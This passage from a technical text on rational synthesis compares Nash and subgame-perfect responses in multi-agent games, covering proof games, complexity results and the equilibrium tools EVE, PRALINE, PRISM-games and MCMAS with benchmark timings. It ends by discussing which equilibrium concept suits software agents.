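Condurache, Oualhadj and Troquard show that, for Nash responses, a system's strategy works exactly when every play it allows meets one of two conditions. Either the system wins the play, or the play passes a point where an agent who loses that play could have forced a win, given the system's strategy. In the second case the play is not an equilibrium outcome, because that agent would have deviated.

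In the shop, staying at home forever passes through such a point if the system serves customers. In the threat game, the play that ends in *s* passes through no such point, because player 2 wins and player 1 cannot force a win at *a*.

The test becomes a zero-sum game in which Eve tries to show that the system has a good strategy and Adam tries to show that it has none. Eve chooses the system's moves, and Adam chooses the moves of all the other agents. At any point Eve may claim that some agent can now force a win, but she must then keep naming that agent's winning moves.

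- If Adam always makes the moves that she names, the agent has to win, or else Eve's claim was false and she loses.
- If Adam makes a different move for the agent, the agent has passed up a win. If it then loses the play, the play is not an equilibrium outcome.

Eve wins if none of her claims is false and either the system wins or an agent that passed up a win loses. Each position records which agents Eve has made claims about and which have passed up a win, so the game has exponentially many positions. But each agent's entry changes at most twice, so for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives a play can stop at the first repeated position, after polynomially many moves. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial space for these objectives.

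Subgame-perfect responses need a different game. Véronique Bruyère, Jean-François Raskin, Alexis Reynouard and Marie van den Bogaard describe one with three players in *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives*:

1. Prover 1 chooses the system's moves.
2. Challenger proposes moves for the other agents and predicts who will win. Challenger wants to show a subgame-perfect response in which the system loses.
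3. Prover 2 may reject a proposal and deviate on an agent's behalf, to show that the response is not an equilibrium. Challenger then makes a new prediction for the subgame.

Prover 1 must not see the exchange between Challenger and Prover 2. The same history can arise either because Challenger proposed it or because Prover 2 deviated. If Prover 1 could tell these cases apart, it could move differently in each. A strategy for the system, however, allows only one move after each history.

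To remove this hidden information, the algorithm first merges the two Provers into one, who has to choose a plan for all the situations that Prover 1 cannot tell apart. It then tracks the set of positions the game might be in. The result is an ordinary parity game whose size is exponential in the size of the arena. Its size is doubly exponential in the number of players, because Challenger's predictions already multiply the positions exponentially.

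The table compares the results for the two kinds of response. The Nash entries are from the 2016 paper by Condurache, Filiot and colleagues. EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME are the classes of problems solvable in exponential and doubly exponential time.

| Problem | Nash responses | Subgame-perfect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, parity objectives | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Non-cooperative, parity objectives | in EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard | in 2EXPTIME, PSPACE-hard |
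| Non-cooperative, parity objectives, fixed number of agents | in PSPACE, NP-hard and coNP-hard | in EXPTIME, NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Non-cooperative, reachability objectives, fixed number of agents | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The known algorithms are slower for subgame-perfect responses than for Nash responses, but the lower bounds are the same, so the problem may not be harder. With reachability objectives and a fixed number of agents, it is enough to record which agents have reached their goals, and this takes a constant amount of information.

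With parity objectives, the non-cooperative problem is not easy even when there are few agents. On every play, the system must either win or ensure that some losing agent could have won by deviating, and this requirement combines several parity conditions. When the number of players is fixed, the algorithm for subgame-perfect responses produces a strategy with exponentially many memory states, and Bruyère and colleagues note that some games require exponential memory.

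Checking a given strategy for parity objectives has the same complexity for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. A designer who finds a candidate strategy in some other way can therefore avoid the computationally demanding search.

### Software

EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, computes Nash equilibria from a description of agents who move simultaneously and an LTL goal for each. It can decide whether an equilibrium exists, check whether a property holds in some or in every equilibrium, and construct equilibrium strategies. EVE translates the input into a parity game and goes through the possible sets of winners one at a time. For each set, it keeps only the positions where the other agents can together prevent any given loser from achieving its goal. It then searches these positions for a play on which exactly the agents in the set win.

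Romain Brenguier's *PRALINE*, written at the LSV laboratory near Paris, also computes Nash equilibria, but only pure ones, in games with simultaneous moves. It uses the suspect game to decide whom to punish. Each state assigns a number to each player, who wants to maximize the largest number that occurs infinitely often. This generalizes a Büchi objective.

In one example, two phones can raise their transmission power step by step from 0 to 2. More power gives a clearer signal but uses more energy and interferes with the other phone. PRALINE finds two equilibrium payoffs, 110 for each phone if both stop at level 1 and 94 for each if both go to level 2. If one phone deviates from the better equilibrium by raising its power to 2, it gets 131 until the other phone does the same, and then both get 94.

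This threat is credible because, by the formula in the example, the other phone would get only about 77 if it stayed at level 1. The worse equilibrium is therefore subgame-perfect too, so subgame perfection does not help a designer who wants the better result. The designer has to suggest the better equilibrium or forbid level 2.

PRISM-games handles both chance and simultaneous moves. Kwiatkowska, Santos and colleagues (2020) use it for two players, or two coalitions, with different goals. At each state, the tool solves a one-round game, using a solver for logical constraints to find candidate equilibria, and chooses the one with the largest total payoff. The result is subgame-perfect because no player can gain by deviating in any state. If the number of rounds is unlimited, the tool computes only approximate equilibria, since an exact one may not exist.

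Because PRISM-games chooses the largest total, it finds what the players could achieve by agreeing on the best equilibrium, not what they will achieve in every equilibrium. In one case study, two robots cross a 10 by 10 grid in opposite directions and fail if they collide. On average, they succeed more often with equilibrium strategies than when one robot pursues the goal alone.

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE and with MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. In one test, servers that hold copies of the same data alternate between answering clients and exchanging updates, and each server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. In the other, processes vote on whose turn it is to read or write a shared record. The table gives times in seconds on a desktop computer, with a limit of two hours.

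| Test | Agents | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data copies: does an equilibrium exist? | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 761 |
| | 7 | 203 | 5,156 | over the limit |
| | 8 | 4,697 | over the limit | over the limit |
| Data copies: does a property hold in some equilibrium? | 4 | 3.5 | 548 | 3,258 |
| | 6 | 634 | over the limit | over the limit |
| Voting: does an equilibrium exist? | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
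| | 7 | 33 | 2,160 | over the limit |
| | 8 | 167 | over the limit | over the limit |
| Voting: does a property hold in every equilibrium? | 5 | 2.9 | 1,555 | over the limit |
| | 8 | 747 | over the limit | over the limit |

EVE's developers ran these tests themselves, and the rows about properties favour EVE. The other two tools cannot check such properties directly, so the developers added two extra agents to each game to turn the question into one about whether an equilibrium exists. Even so, EVE's running time grows quickly. With eight copies of the data, EVE needs more than an hour to decide whether an equilibrium exists, although the arena has only 256 states.

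Most of this time goes into translating the goals and the system description into a parity game. The 2026 polynomial-time algorithms for zero-sum parity games would not speed up this step, so simpler goals would help more.

The tools can also give different answers about whether an equilibrium exists, because they make different assumptions about what the agents remember and see. In EVE's model, agents see each other's actions, whereas in PRALINE's they see only the resulting states. In the earlier game where two players may secretly defect and send the token to *court*, the threat of punishment deters defection in EVE's model but not in PRALINE's. In a test with 50 states, EVE found an equilibrium and PRALINE correctly reported that none exists in its model. MCMAS considers only memoryless strategies, and it missed equilibria that the other two tools found in a game with 12 states.

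### Which concept suits software agents

A program follows its instructions even if they harm its owner, which weakens a common objection to Nash equilibrium, that people would not carry out a threat that harms them. Suppose that the owners in the threat game must submit their programs at the same time and cannot change them afterwards. If player 2's program is written to move from *b* to *y*, it will do so whenever the token reaches *b*. The Nash equilibria, including the one that ends in *s*, are exactly the pairs of programs in which neither owner would want to switch to a different program while the other's stayed the same. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that refinements such as subgame perfection are useful, but consider Nash equilibrium the natural starting point for analysing multi-agent systems.

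An owner who can publish a program first can gain by making a threat. Suppose that the payoffs are (1, 3) at *s*, (2, 2) at *x* and (0, 0) at *y*. If neither player publishes a program, player 2 moves from *b* to *x*, so the only subgame-perfect outcome is *x*. But if player 2 first publishes a program that moves from *b* to *y* and cannot change it, player 1 does best to go to *s*, and player 2 gets 3 instead of 2.

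Subgame perfection still gives the right prediction here if the model treats publishing the program as a move in the game. Applied to the original game alone, it wrongly predicts *x*. In rational synthesis, only one player can make such a commitment. Bruyère and colleagues assume that the system keeps to its published strategy, and that the other agents respond to it but cannot bind themselves.

The case for subgame perfection is that few programs are really fixed. If the token reached *b*, player 2's owner would want to replace a program that was about to lose. An agent that works out during the play how to achieve its goal from each position would also choose *x*. In both cases the threat to move to *y* is empty, even if it is in the published code. Brice and colleagues consider subgame-perfect equilibrium better suited to sequential games, and point out that it is often easier to identify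 the goals of a human or a complex robot than to model its behaviour. A designer who knows only player 2's goal has good reason to expect *x*, but would need to know player 2's program to expect *y*.

Faults are another reason to prefer a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A lost message or a bug may bring the token to *b* although player 1's program was supposed to go to *s*. In the Nash equilibrium that relies on the threat, both players then lose. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies still form a Nash equilibrium after the fault, and both players win. A designer who writes all the programs and wants every agent to have a reason to use them should therefore suggest a subgame-perfect equilibrium if one gives the desired outcome. The agents can check the suggestion in polynomial time for either kind of equilibrium, if the objectives are parity objectives and the strategies are given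 as finite machines.

A designer who does not write the other agents' programs can first test the system against all Nash responses. If it passes, it also works against all subgame-perfect responses, so the designer does not need to decide which concept describes the agents better. If it fails against Nash responses but passes against subgame-perfect ones, the counterexample must contain a threat that is not credible, and the designer can ask whether the agent who makes it could be bound to carry it out. In the game with the *gate*, that agent is player 2. If the designer can change the arena, deleting the edge from *b* to *y* removes the threat, and entering then wins for the system under both concepts.
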